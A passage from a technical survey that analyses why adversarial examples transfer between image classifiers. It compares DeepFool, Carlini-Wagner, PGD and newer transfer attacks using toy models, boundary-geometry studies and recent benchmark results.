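| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (−1, 0) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2% |

DeepFool's formula moves the input by −(2/101) · (1, 10), a distance of 0.199, to about (1.98, −0.198). Nearly all of the change is in feature 2, which ends up 4 standard deviations from its mean. Only about one natural input in 13,000 is that far from the mean. The 2% overshoot then flips the surrogate's label, but the target's score is still almost 1, so its label doesn't change.

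Continuing in the same direction does fool the target after crossing its boundary at a distance of 0.39, where the surrogate's score is −1.96 and feature 2 is almost 8 standard deviations out. A Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 2 would end just beyond that point. In this example, higher confidence makes the attack transfer but also makes the input even less like the data.

The norm makes little difference to this pattern. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses a similar model with normally distributed features, where an L2 perturbation follows the classifier's weights and an L-infinity perturbation follows only their signs. In the example above, an L-infinity attack changes both features by 0.18 to reach the surrogate's boundary and would have to change both by 0.33 to reach the target's. Feature 2 is then 3.6 standard deviations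 from its mean at the surrogate's boundary and 6.7 at the target's.

If an in-distribution attack has to keep feature 2 within 2 standard deviations, the nearest point it can reach on the surrogate's boundary is about (1, −0.1), five times as far away as the point DeepFool finds. The target still labels the input at (1, −0.1) correctly, so staying in distribution isn't enough for an attack to transfer. Moving along feature 1 alone takes a distance of 2 and reaches the surrogate's and the target's boundaries at the same point, (0, 0).

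Real images show a similar difference in distance. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports an experiment that ran PGD in three ways: without a constraint, with every step projected onto a local estimate of the data manifold, and with every step projected off it. On-manifold examples lay 3.6 times as far from the original as unconstrained ones on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. Off-manifold examples were only 1% to 3% further away than unconstrained ones. An attack that minimizes perturbation size will therefore tend to leave the manifold unless it is constrained to stay on it.

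### When the correct label changes

At (0, 0), the two classes are equally likely. Beyond it, at (−1, 0), both classifiers predict "negative" and are very probably right. This example illustrates the main objection to in-distribution and class-distribution attacks, which is that the altered input may really belong to another class, in which case the attack has found no error.

Whether such a case counts as a success depends on the definition. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions, with c(x) as the correct label of x:

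- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′).
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x).

DeepFool's example meets all three definitions. The input at (−1, 0) meets the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, but not the error-region definition if its correct label is now "negative". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the three definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, because a small perturbation almost never changes the correct label. In-distribution attacks need larger perturbations, so this assumption is less reliable for them. The attack success rate is usually measured against the original label, as in the corrupted-instance definition, so it also counts inputs whose correct label has changed to match the prediction.

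Papers on in-distribution attacks vary in how carefully they exclude altered images whose true class has changed. *OMG-ATTACK* (2023) requires the altered image to be misclassified relative to its original label and to lie somewhere in the union of all the class manifolds. A genuine image of another class would satisfy both conditions. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) more strictly requires the original class to remain the most probable one under the true data distribution. The stricter definition is the right one, but nobody can calculate those probabilities for photographs, so experimenters have to rely on human judgement or a separate model.

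Artificial data make the condition testable. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses points on concentric spheres, with the radius as the class. Its attack runs PGD for up to 1,000 steps and rescales the point to its original radius after each one, so the altered point stays in the data and keeps its class, and any misclassification is a real error. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses artificial images called Squiggles and attacks the numbers that generate them, so the correct label can be recalculated after the attack. Larger attacks changed the correct label more often, and the altered images also became easier to classify. A success rate measured against the original labels would have risen with attack size partly because more of those labels were no longer correct.

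The objection does not rule out in-distribution attacks. In the two-feature example, the surrogate's boundary passes through (1, −0.1), where feature 2 has a typical value and the positive class is still 98% likely to be correct. Such errors exist because the surrogate gives weight to feature 2, which carries no information. At (0.5, −0.1), on the target's boundary, the probability has fallen to 88%. As an attack moves from these points toward (0, 0), it transfers better, but the label becomes less certain.

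### How close different models' boundaries are

The example assumes that the surrogate's and target's boundaries are similar. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested this on MNIST with logistic regression, a support vector machine (another simple classifier) and a neural network. From each test image they moved in a straight line towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, or towards a random input that the model labelled differently. They recorded how far each model's boundary was along the line and took the gap between the two models:

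gap = | distance to the surrogate's boundary − distance to the target's boundary |.

For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the surrogate's boundary. With two neural networks, the average distance in the adversarial direction was 1.64 and the average gap was 0.32, so a perturbation about 20% longer than the minimum would reach the target's boundary in a typical case. The gap is an absolute value, and the target's boundary is sometimes the closer one, in which case even a minimum-norm example transfers. Gaps were much larger when the support vector machine was the surrogate, probably because of how the implementation handled multiple classes.

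When the target had undergone an early form of adversarial training, the average gap rose to 0.63. The total distance of 2.27 was still far below the length of 5 that Tramèr and colleagues allowed their attack. They argued that the defence had mostly damaged the gradients a white-box attacker needs and had barely moved the boundary. That finding is from 2017 and covers small networks. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026, discussed below) measured clearly larger boundary distances after adversarial training.

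Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many perturbations at right angles to one another each raise the loss enough to change a model's label. If each must raise the loss by at least a fraction a of what a step of the same length along the gradient would, there can be at most 1/a² of them, which is 4 for a = 1/2 and 100 for a = 1/10. With an L2 length of up to 5, they found an average of 44 such directions on a fully connected surrogate, and 25 of these transferred to a deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. For convolutional networks, they found 15 directions on the surrogate, and only about 2 transferred.

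An appendix compares a single gradient step of fixed length with a method closer to DeepFool, which searches only the region around an image where the network is exactly linear and can give smaller perturbations. The smaller perturbations transferred 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the gradient step. Both rates cover only images that both models labelled correctly before the attack and for which the attack fooled the surrogate. The experiment did not rescale the small perturbations to the larger length, so the difference in transfer could come from size, direction or both.

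### An attack from class averages, and a case with no transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no surrogate. It moves an image from its own class's average towards the other class's average:

r = −ε · y · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖,

where y is +1 or −1, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average images of the two classes. In the terms used here, it is a very simple class-distribution attack. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, with an L2 length of 4, it had these effects:

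| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The digits remained easy to read, although some showed a faint trace of the other digit. The objection that the attack changes the true label is therefore weaker here than in the two-feature example, where the line between the class averages contains everything that distinguishes the classes. Adding a blurred average 7 to an image of a 3 does not turn the 3 into a 7.

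A theorem in the same paper treats a classifier as a transformation of the input followed by a linear model, and gives two conditions under which this attack fools the classifier with a probability above zero. The linear model must roughly follow the difference between the class averages after the transformation, and the transformation must preserve the direction of the perturbation well enough. The guarantee is weak, and the convolutional network misclassified 24% of the shifted digits even though it did not meet the second condition.

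However, adversarial examples do not always transfer, even between accurate models trained on the same data. On the original 3s and 7s, ordinary gradient attacks of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model used the pixels, but the linear model could not compute a product and still relied on the digits' shapes. Each model was still easy to fool with its own small perturbation, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether natural datasets contain anything like this.

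A shared input space also helps attacks transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but whose internal representations are oriented differently. Every perturbation of the input transfers between them, but a perturbation added to the internal representation usually does not, because the same vector affects the two outputs differently. In-distribution attacks that work through a generative model avoid this problem because the generator outputs an image that any classifier can take as input.

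### Newer work on boundary geometry and input dimension

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) extend the search for multiple directions to larger networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images and two ResNet architectures, they found the direction with the nearest boundary, then the nearest at right angles to it, and so on. They also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within each subspace spanned by these directions. This distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions. On the normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable only after the fiftieth direction. These results support the claim that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, but the study examined each network separately and did not measure how much different networks' regions overlap.

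The study also found that boundaries between an image and its adversarial version were more curved than boundaries between two test images, and that adversarial training made them flatter. The training method affected both distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

Architecture affects transfer. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), an adversary trained against one ResNet produced perturbations that transferred much better to four other ResNets than to four vision transformers. Two boundaries can be equally far from an image and equally flat but face different directions, and the direction determines whether one perturbation crosses both. Training also affects direction. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better, and attributes this to the models' reliance on the same meaningful parts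 of the image. It compares which pixels influence each model, and the results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

Another line of theory explains adversarial examples by the number of input dimensions. In a high-dimensional space with evenly spread data, nearly every point lies close to the edge of any large region, including the region a classifier assigns to a class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate one such theorem for inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1. If a class's region fills less than half of the space, the probability that an input of that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε is at least

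1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. For evenly spread data, U = 1, and at ε = 1 the bound is 99.3%. At U = 1,000 it is negative and gives no information.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes. Each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space as resolution rose, so U grows quickly and the theorem no longer applies. Adversarial examples still became easier to find at higher resolutions, and the small extra distortion needed for a targeted attack shrank. Something other than evenly spread data must explain this, and the paper leaves open whether it is the data, the networks or both. The finding about class size is more useful for understanding in-distribution attacks, because if the classes fill so little of the space, most directions away from an image lead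 out of the data.

### Similar gradients

The distance measurements describe where boundaries lie, but an attacker works with gradients. *TRS* (2021), named after its Transferability Reduced Smooth training method, gives bounds on transfer in terms of the two models' loss gradients. For a fixed attack radius, the probability of transfer is at least

C − k · √(1 − S),

where S is the lowest cosine similarity between the models' gradients at any input, and C and k depend on the attack's radius, its success on the surrogate, the models' clean errors and their smoothness. A smooth model is one whose gradient changes slowly as the input changes.

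In the two-feature example, the gradients (1, 10) and (1, 5) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, but DeepFool's example fails to transfer because the algorithm stops too soon. Similar gradients help an attack transfer only if the perturbation is long enough. The bound is also loose. Every successful attack transfers between two identical models, yet the published formula gives zero or less for them because it compares one model's worst case with the other's.

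The experiments offer better support than the bound. Under 50-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an ensemble (several models whose predictions are combined) trained only to have dissimilar gradients classified none of the MNIST digits correctly, while an ensemble also trained for smoothness classified 93% correctly. When a model's gradients change quickly around an image, the gradients measured at that image are a poor guide to how the model behaves nearby.

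### Staying close to the data or moving away from it

Two arguments about how the data distribution affects transfer seem to contradict each other. An appendix to *TRS* links transfer to a small shift from the data distribution, whereas Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that moving an image out of its distribution makes it transfer better.

The *TRS* result measures drift by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the shares of natural and attacked inputs that fall in any one region. If some region contains 2% of natural inputs and 30% of attacked ones, the distance is at least 0.28. Suppose that the drift is at most ρ and that the surrogate and target each mislabel at most a share e of natural inputs. The two models then disagree on at most 2e of natural inputs. The inputs on which they disagree form a region, so the share of attacked inputs in it is at most 2e + ρ. With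 only two classes, a target that agrees with a wrong surrogate is also wrong. An attack that fools the surrogate on a share s of inputs must therefore fool the target on at least

s − 2e − ρ.

With s = 0.95, e = 0.03 and ρ = 0.1, the target is fooled at least 79% of the time.

This looks like a strong argument for in-distribution attacks, but it depends on what happens to the correct labels. Assume that every input has one correct label and that the attack changes it for a share λ of inputs. The surrogate's errors also form a region, which contains at most e of natural inputs and hence at most e + ρ of attacked ones. The attack can succeed only by reaching that region or by changing the correct label, so

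s ≤ e + ρ + λ, and therefore s − 2e − ρ ≤ λ − e.

The guaranteed transfer rate is never higher than the share of inputs whose correct label has changed, so the theorem guarantees no transfer for an attack that preserves every correct label. In the numerical case, λ must be at least 0.82.

The two-feature example shows both extremes. An attack that reverses the sign of feature 1, turning (2, 0) into (−2, 0), leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so ρ = 0. Nearly every prediction changes on any accurate model because the class has changed. DeepFool preserves the class but moves almost every input to a thin strip along the surrogate's boundary, where natural inputs are rare. Its ρ is above 0.9, which makes the bound useless.

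Zhu and colleagues assume instead that models label new images correctly when those images come from the same distribution as the training images, and have difficulty with other images. Moving an image out of p(x | y) should therefore make many models stop predicting y, and moving it into p(x | c) should make them predict c.

The two arguments refer to different distributions. *TRS* limits the drift from p(x), which covers all the classes together, while Zhu and colleagues move the image away from p(x | y), which covers only one class. An image can leave its class and remain typical of the data by joining another class. In that case, both arguments predict transfer, and the label-change objection applies to both. If the image leaves every class, the *TRS* guarantee no longer applies, but this doesn't contradict the claim by Zhu and colleagues, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition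 for transfer.

Zhu and colleagues' assumption is still doubtful as a general rule. In the two-feature example, (2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5) are both 10 standard deviations from the mean on feature 2. Both models mislabel the first point, with scores of −3 and −0.5, but label the second correctly and more confidently than before, with scores of 7 and 4.5. Leaving the distribution helps the attack only if the move lowers the true class's score on both models. The assumption is more plausible for ImageNet, where an unfamiliar image could be given any of 999 wrong labels, but it remains an empirical claim.

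As support, Zhu and colleagues show that their untargeted examples score as further out of distribution than PGD's on two networks. The score, Energy, is computed from a classifier's logits, so it measures data density only indirectly. The scores show that the images moved out of distribution, but not that this caused the transfer. Fine-tuning may also make the surrogate's gradients more similar to the target's, and in *TRS* the lower and upper bounds on transfer both rise with gradient similarity.

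## Transfer experiments with DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and other margin attacks

DeepFool examples and Carlini-Wagner examples made at κ = 0 seldom fool a second network, even one with the same architecture and training data. At a high κ, Carlini-Wagner examples can transfer almost every time. But a higher κ also makes the perturbation larger, so the improvement alone doesn't explain why the low-confidence examples fail.

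### The effect of κ on MNIST

To test how κ affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training set in half and trained one network on each half. They made targeted examples on the first network at values of κ from 0 to 40 and tested them on the second. The transfer rate rose linearly until about κ = 20, where it was close to 100%, and then levelled off.

Transfer to a second network trained with defensive distillation reached 100% only at κ = 40. A more distant decision boundary might explain the need for a higher κ, since white-box examples lay at an average L2 distance of 2.2 on a distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on an ordinary one. Distillation also makes a network's logits roughly 100 times larger, but that can't explain it, because κ is measured in the surrogate's logits, not the target's.

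This experiment gives only transfer rates, but a later one also gives perturbation lengths. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used the same half-and-half split and achieved 98% transfer with a mean L2 length of 5.1. White-box examples on an undefended MNIST network averaged 2.05, so 98% transfer took perturbations about two and a half times as long. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is a change of 0.18 per pixel instead of 0.07.

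Tramèr and colleagues' measurements on MNIST imply that making a perturbation about 20% longer is typically enough to fool a second network. This is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's result, because their attack was targeted and fooled the second network on nearly every image, including those where the two networks' boundaries are far apart.

Adversarial examples need less added distortion to transfer when the two systems have more in common. In another MNIST experiment in the 2017 paper, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector attached to it, a second network designed to recognise adversarial inputs. Low-confidence examples already transferred between two such detectors 84% of the time. Raising the confidence increased this to 98% and lengthened the perturbations by 28%.

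### DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD on the same networks

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, ran all three attacks between the same pairs of networks. They trained ten copies of each network from different random starting weights and used each copy as a surrogate for the other nine. PGD took 40 steps with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and Carlini-Wagner took 100 steps at κ = 0 and κ = 30. The transfer rate is the number of images that fooled the target divided by the number that fooled the surrogate, counting only images that both networks first labelled correctly.

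The table gives the average rates on CIFAR-10. SGD and Adam are two common training algorithms, and VGG11-BN is VGG11 with extra layers that normalise its internal signals.

| Network and training algorithm | PGD | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 89.9% | 3.9% | 82.9% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 98.2% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 3.7% |
| VGG11, SGD | 58.6% | 6.3% | 95.1% | 15.8% |
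| VGG11, Adam | 51.8% | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| VGG11-BN, SGD | 83.0% | 3.4% | 86.8% | 5.3% |
| VGG11-BN, Adam | 49.1% | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 transferred between 2% and 9% of the time. These conditions favour transfer, because the surrogate and target differ only in their starting weights. Ravikumar and colleagues also tested transfer between architectures, with κ = 15 on CIFAR-10 and κ = 30 on ImageNet. Carlini-Wagner examples transferred much less often on ImageNet than on the smaller CIFAR-10 images.

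Ravikumar and colleagues argue that the transfer rates are low because, without a confidence requirement, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner find low-confidence examples whose perturbations suit one particular network. Raising Carlini-Wagner's confidence parameter, κ, improved transfer but made the perturbation larger. They did not try the same change on DeepFool because it would defeat the attack's purpose of finding a small perturbation. They therefore advise against using DeepFool for transfer attacks and leave it out of their remaining tests.

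That is a reasonable decision for someone choosing an attack, but it leaves open whether DeepFool's directions are any worse than the others. The attacks in the table used perturbations of very different sizes, as the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show:

| Attack | L2, SGD | L-infinity, SGD | L2, Adam | L-infinity, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.41 | 0.031 | 1.43 | 0.031 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 0.019 | 0.14 | 0.018 |
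| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 0.086 | 0.27 | 0.033 |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 0.008 | 0.28 | 0.006 |

On the SGD-trained network, PGD's perturbations were about 8 times as long as Carlini-Wagner's at κ = 0 and more than 3 times as long as DeepFool's. The comparison between the two minimum-norm attacks is also uneven, because Carlini-Wagner minimised the L2 norm, while Ravikumar and colleagues probably ran the L-infinity version of DeepFool, which changes all values equally. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 0.008 gives an L2 length of 0.44, which is close to DeepFool's average of 0.41.

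### What κ = 30 means on different networks

κ = 30 worked much better on the SGD-trained networks than on the Adam-trained ones. Moving from κ = 0 to κ = 30 made the perturbations 5.6 times as long on the SGD-trained ResNet-18 but only 1.9 times as long on the Adam-trained one. The likely reason is that the Adam-trained network has larger logits, so a lead of 30 requires a smaller change to the image.

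Another result in *TREND* fits this explanation. On the Adam-trained VGG11, PGD fooled the surrogate on an average of 3,288 images, while Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 fooled it on 8,277. Large logits would cause this gap, because they make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and PGD normally follows that gradient. PGD's low count on the surrogate also makes its transfer rate of 51.8% look better than it is. PGD fooled the target on 1,681 images, which is about 20% of the 8,277 that Carlini-Wagner fooled on the surrogate. Carlini-Wagner at κ = 30 still did worse, fooling the target on 491.

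The same effect probably explains much of the asymmetry Ravikumar and colleagues report between training algorithms, in which examples made on SGD-trained networks transfer well to Adam-trained ones but not the reverse. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner's transfer rate at κ = 30 was 88.3% from SGD to Adam and 14.9% from Adam to SGD. PGD, whose budget doesn't depend on the logits, had rates of 91.6% and 95.3%. On the VGG networks, PGD also shows some asymmetry, but much less than Carlini-Wagner. Future comparisons could avoid the problem by setting κ separately for each surrogate so that the perturbations have the same average length.

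### Length, depth and overfitting

Weak transfer has three possible causes, each of which should produce different results. If the perturbation is too short, extending it in the same direction should be enough to make it transfer. If the attack stops at the surrogate's boundary, an example further past that boundary should transfer better than another with a perturbation of equal length. If the perturbation overfits by exploiting features peculiar to the surrogate, it should fail to transfer at a length and confidence at which other perturbations succeed.

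The two-feature example from the theory of transfer can illustrate overfitting. DeepFool moves in the direction −(1, 10), which eventually crosses the boundary of the target x1 + 5 · x2. If the target's score were x1 − 5 · x2, every step in that direction would raise the score, so the attack would not transfer at any length or any value of κ.

There is good evidence that the length of a perturbation affects how well it transfers. Ravikumar and colleagues fitted a curve of transfer against attack strength and found that it rose throughout. They also found that both PGD and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 30 transferred poorly to networks that round each input value to one or two bits. In a plot of the region around one image, this rounding moved the decision boundary further away in most directions. A more direct test would be to multiply DeepFool's perturbations by a constant and try them again on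 the target, but *TREND* does not include one.

Depth past the boundary also appears to matter apart from L2 length. On the Adam-trained ResNet-18, DeepFool's examples had an average L2 length of 0.283 and transferred 3.7% of the time, while Carlini-Wagner's at κ = 30 had an average length of 0.265 and transferred 25.1% of the time. L2 length can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate depth either, because the Carlini-Wagner examples contained much larger changes to individual values. On the Adam-trained VGG11, transfer rates were only 2.2% for DeepFool, at an average length of 0.340, and 5.9% for Carlini-Wagner, at 0.369.

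The best evidence of overfitting comes from attacks that have the same budget and nearly always fool the surrogate. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. I-FGSM, which takes ten smaller steps within the same L-infinity budget, fooled ResNet-50 on nearly 100% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%.

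Part of that difference may come from the length of the perturbation, since FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget and I-FGSM doesn't have to. But MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM's ten steps, fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images and VGG-16 on 57.9%. MEF, the strongest gradient method in the benchmark, reached 95.3% on VGG-16 with the same budget and number of steps. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and MEF all go well past the surrogate's boundary, so stopping too soon cannot explain why I-FGSM transfers so much less often than MEF.

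Overfitting therefore also affects attacks that don't minimize the perturbation norm. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 are more exposed to it because their perturbations are so short that even a small mismatch between the source and target models' decision boundaries is enough to make them fail.

### Logit losses in targeted attacks

*TREND* shows that an attack with a margin loss built from logits can transfer very well, despite the weak results for Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0. On the SGD-trained VGG11, Carlini-Wagner at κ = 30 transferred 95.1% of the time, compared with 58.6% for PGD. Its average perturbation was shorter than PGD's in L2 (1.19 compared with 1.57) but about four times as large in L-infinity, so the comparison doesn't show that the margin loss is better.

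Zhao and colleagues' *On Success and Simplicity* (2021) proposed an even simpler loss for targeted attacks. The attack raises the target class's logit, f_t(x′), as far as it can within a fixed budget, typically over 300 steps. Cross-entropy instead raises log p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target class. The gradient of log p_t is

∇ log p_t = (1 − p_t) · (∇f_t − Σ q_i ∇f_i), summed over all classes i other than t,

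where q_i is the probability of class i divided by the total probability of all classes other than t.

The bracket is a soft version of the Carlini-Wagner margin, with a weighted average of the rival classes in place of the highest one. The factor in front of it shrinks as the attack succeeds, from 0.5 when p_t is 0.5 to 0.001 when p_t is 0.999. The logit loss has no such factor, so it keeps pushing at full strength after the surrogate is confident. It also leaves out the rival classes. Carlini-Wagner's targeted penalty includes the highest rival and stops pushing when the target's lead reaches κ.

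Wang and colleagues tested the logit attack with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The attack produced the chosen label for 57.2% of images on ResNet-50, 22.8% on VGG-16 and 2.4% on ViT. Po+Trip, an older attack that combines a different distance measure with a penalty on the original class, succeeded for 100% on ResNet-50 but only 5.0% on VGG-16 and 0.8% on ViT. Logit Margin, a later method that rescales the logits using measures such as the gap between the top two, did about as well as the logit attack, with 21.9% on VGG-16.

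The benchmark's published averages include the surrogate, which hides part of this difference. Without the surrogate, the logit attack averages about 11% over the other 12 models, and Po+Trip about 4%. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on a network's intermediate layers transfer better than attacks on its logits, and list Po+Trip and a method called FFT among their examples. Their figures support this only for CFM, which mixes the altered image's internal features with those of clean images and averages about 32% without the surrogate. FFT averages about 6%, well below the logit attack.

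These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the logit loss, because the table has no plain cross-entropy attack. The closest is Self-University, which applies cross-entropy to the whole image and a random crop while making their features more similar. Its average success rate, excluding the surrogate, is about 3%. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that logit-based losses prevent transfer, but measuring how much better they are than cross-entropy would require a test that changes only the loss.

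### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark collects more than a hundred transfer attacks and sorts them into six categories by what they change. The untargeted tests use 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ten steps for iterative attacks. The targets are convolutional networks, vision transformers and five defended models. Most of the attacks build on MI-FGSM and use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

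The table gives the method with the highest average in each category. The average covers all 13 models, including the surrogate.

| Category | What the attack changes | Best method | Success on ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | How it computes or combines gradients | MEF | 68.4% | 77.5% |
| Input transformation | The image, before each gradient computation | OPS | 90.6% | 91.2% |
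| Advanced objective | The loss, often to target internal features | BFA | 52.7% | 71.6% |
| Generation-based | The search itself, which a trained generator replaces | LTP | 53.5% | 75.1% |
| Model-related | The surrogate or its gradient flow | DRA | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| Ensemble-based | The number of surrogates | MBA | 53.7% | 74.1% |

Plain I-FGSM averages 27.7%. DRA is the class-distribution attack by Zhu and colleagues. The ensemble row can't be compared directly with the others because the benchmark's ensemble attacks use four convolutional networks as surrogates, and the average includes all four.

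The result tables do not include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, so the benchmark can't be used to rank them against newer transfer attacks, but it does suggest why they would transfer poorly. MEF searches for a flat region, where small changes to the altered image leave the loss high. OPS averages over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the input. Both methods favour examples that still fool the surrogate after slight changes. A minimum-norm attack instead returns an image very close to correctly classified ones, so a slight change can restore the correct label.

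Testing under the common protocol also reveals weak baselines in earlier papers. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, two later gradient methods, average 36.3% and 39.9%, well below the 52.7% of the older VMI-FGSM. Some input-transformation attacks also fail to beat DEM, an earlier attack in the same category. Wang and colleagues note that several papers compared new input-transformation attacks with gradient-based ones, which are often weaker. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and then testing whether methods from different categories work together.

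Smaller choices can also distort the results. The standard software library for these networks has updated its ResNet weights, and the new versions are more robust, so papers that all report attacking ResNet-50 may be attacking different models. Some studies also test altered images as exact decimal values, although a real attacker would usually have to save them as image files first. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them, which matters especially for Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0 because its examples can stop working when the pixel values are rounded.

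### A stricter protocol

A budget of 16/255 is large enough to be visible in many images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that success at this size may reflect damage to the image's content, which would reduce any model's accuracy, rather than a weakness shared by the surrogate and target. Their main test reduces the untargeted budget to 4/255. They also run targeted attacks at 16/255, reasoning that general damage is unlikely to produce one particular wrong label. A further test uses surrogates and targets that share an architecture but differ in whether they had adversarial training.

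All the tests use only images, usually 500, that every surrogate and target labels correctly before the attack. This clean-correct subset excludes existing misclassifications, which the benchmark's formula counts as successes. The attacker has a single surrogate and cannot query the target.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks from the benchmark's public code on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows the attacks' average success on three other ordinary networks, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B.

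| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

At 4/255, every attack still fooled the surrogate on at least 94% of images, but the best average transfer rate fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. For targeted attacks at 4/255, it fell to 0.3%.

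The untargeted success rates at 16/255 are lower here than in the benchmark. OPS fooled ViT on 90.6% of images in the benchmark and ViT-B on 65.0% here, while MEF's rate fell from 68.4% to 33.8%. Using only images that the model classified correctly before the attack can explain only a small part of the drop. I-FGSM's rate on ViT in the benchmark was 7.5%, which includes errors on clean images, so the model can't have mislabelled many images before the attack. Differences between the versions of the networks are a more likely cause.

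A smaller budget leaves the attack less room to reach the target's boundary, which would make even real shared weaknesses harder to exploit. The fall at 4/255 therefore does not prove that transfer at 16/255 came mostly from damage to the image content. PGD had the same 16/255 limit and averaged only 6.2%, so a perturbation of that size is evidently not enough to make these networks fail, and the direction must matter. Some directions may damage the content more than others, but a human or a separate model would have to judge that. The 4/255 result is better understood as a measurement at a smaller perturbation size than as the true transfer rate.

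The choice of surrogate had an equally large effect. At 16/255, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks 78.5% of the time on average, compared with 6.2% for those made on the ordinary ResNet-50. Since the attack and budget were the same, this again suggests overfitting to the ordinary surrogate. The advantage was much smaller at 4/255, at least between two ResNet-50s. PGD examples transferred from the adversarially trained one to the ordinary one 5.6% of the time and in the other direction 0.4% of the time, so a shared architecture is not enough for transfer.

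The targeted results need more caution. Several attacks also did poorly on the surrogate. AWT produced the chosen label there on 13.6% of images and BFA on 27.0%. The published settings also list ten steps for targeted attacks on classifiers, whereas the benchmark uses 300, so some of the near-zero rates may reflect attacks that stopped too early.

PGD's 2.8% transfer rate at 4/255 is the most relevant figure for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. PGD does not stop at the boundary, and it fooled the surrogate on every image, yet its examples almost never transferred. In *TREND*, DeepFool's average L-infinity perturbation on CIFAR-10 was between about 1.5/255 and 3.3/255, which is below the 4/255 budget. The datasets and networks differ, but an ordinary fixed-budget attack would probably also transfer poorly with perturbations this small.

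### Equal time and equal knowledge

Most studies of transfer give each attack the same number of steps. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK*, argue that real attackers are limited by time rather than by steps. Many recent methods compute gradients for several copies of the image at every step, so ten of their steps can take much longer than ten steps of I-FGSM. When Suya and colleagues set a time limit instead, some attacks could run for more steps and succeeded more often.

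The attacks should also start with the same information. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave their own method more knowledge of the target, or more resources, than the older methods they compared it with. For one of these papers, Suya and colleagues gave surrogate models to the older attack, which could query the target but had not used surrogates. This overturned the paper's claim that its own method was better.

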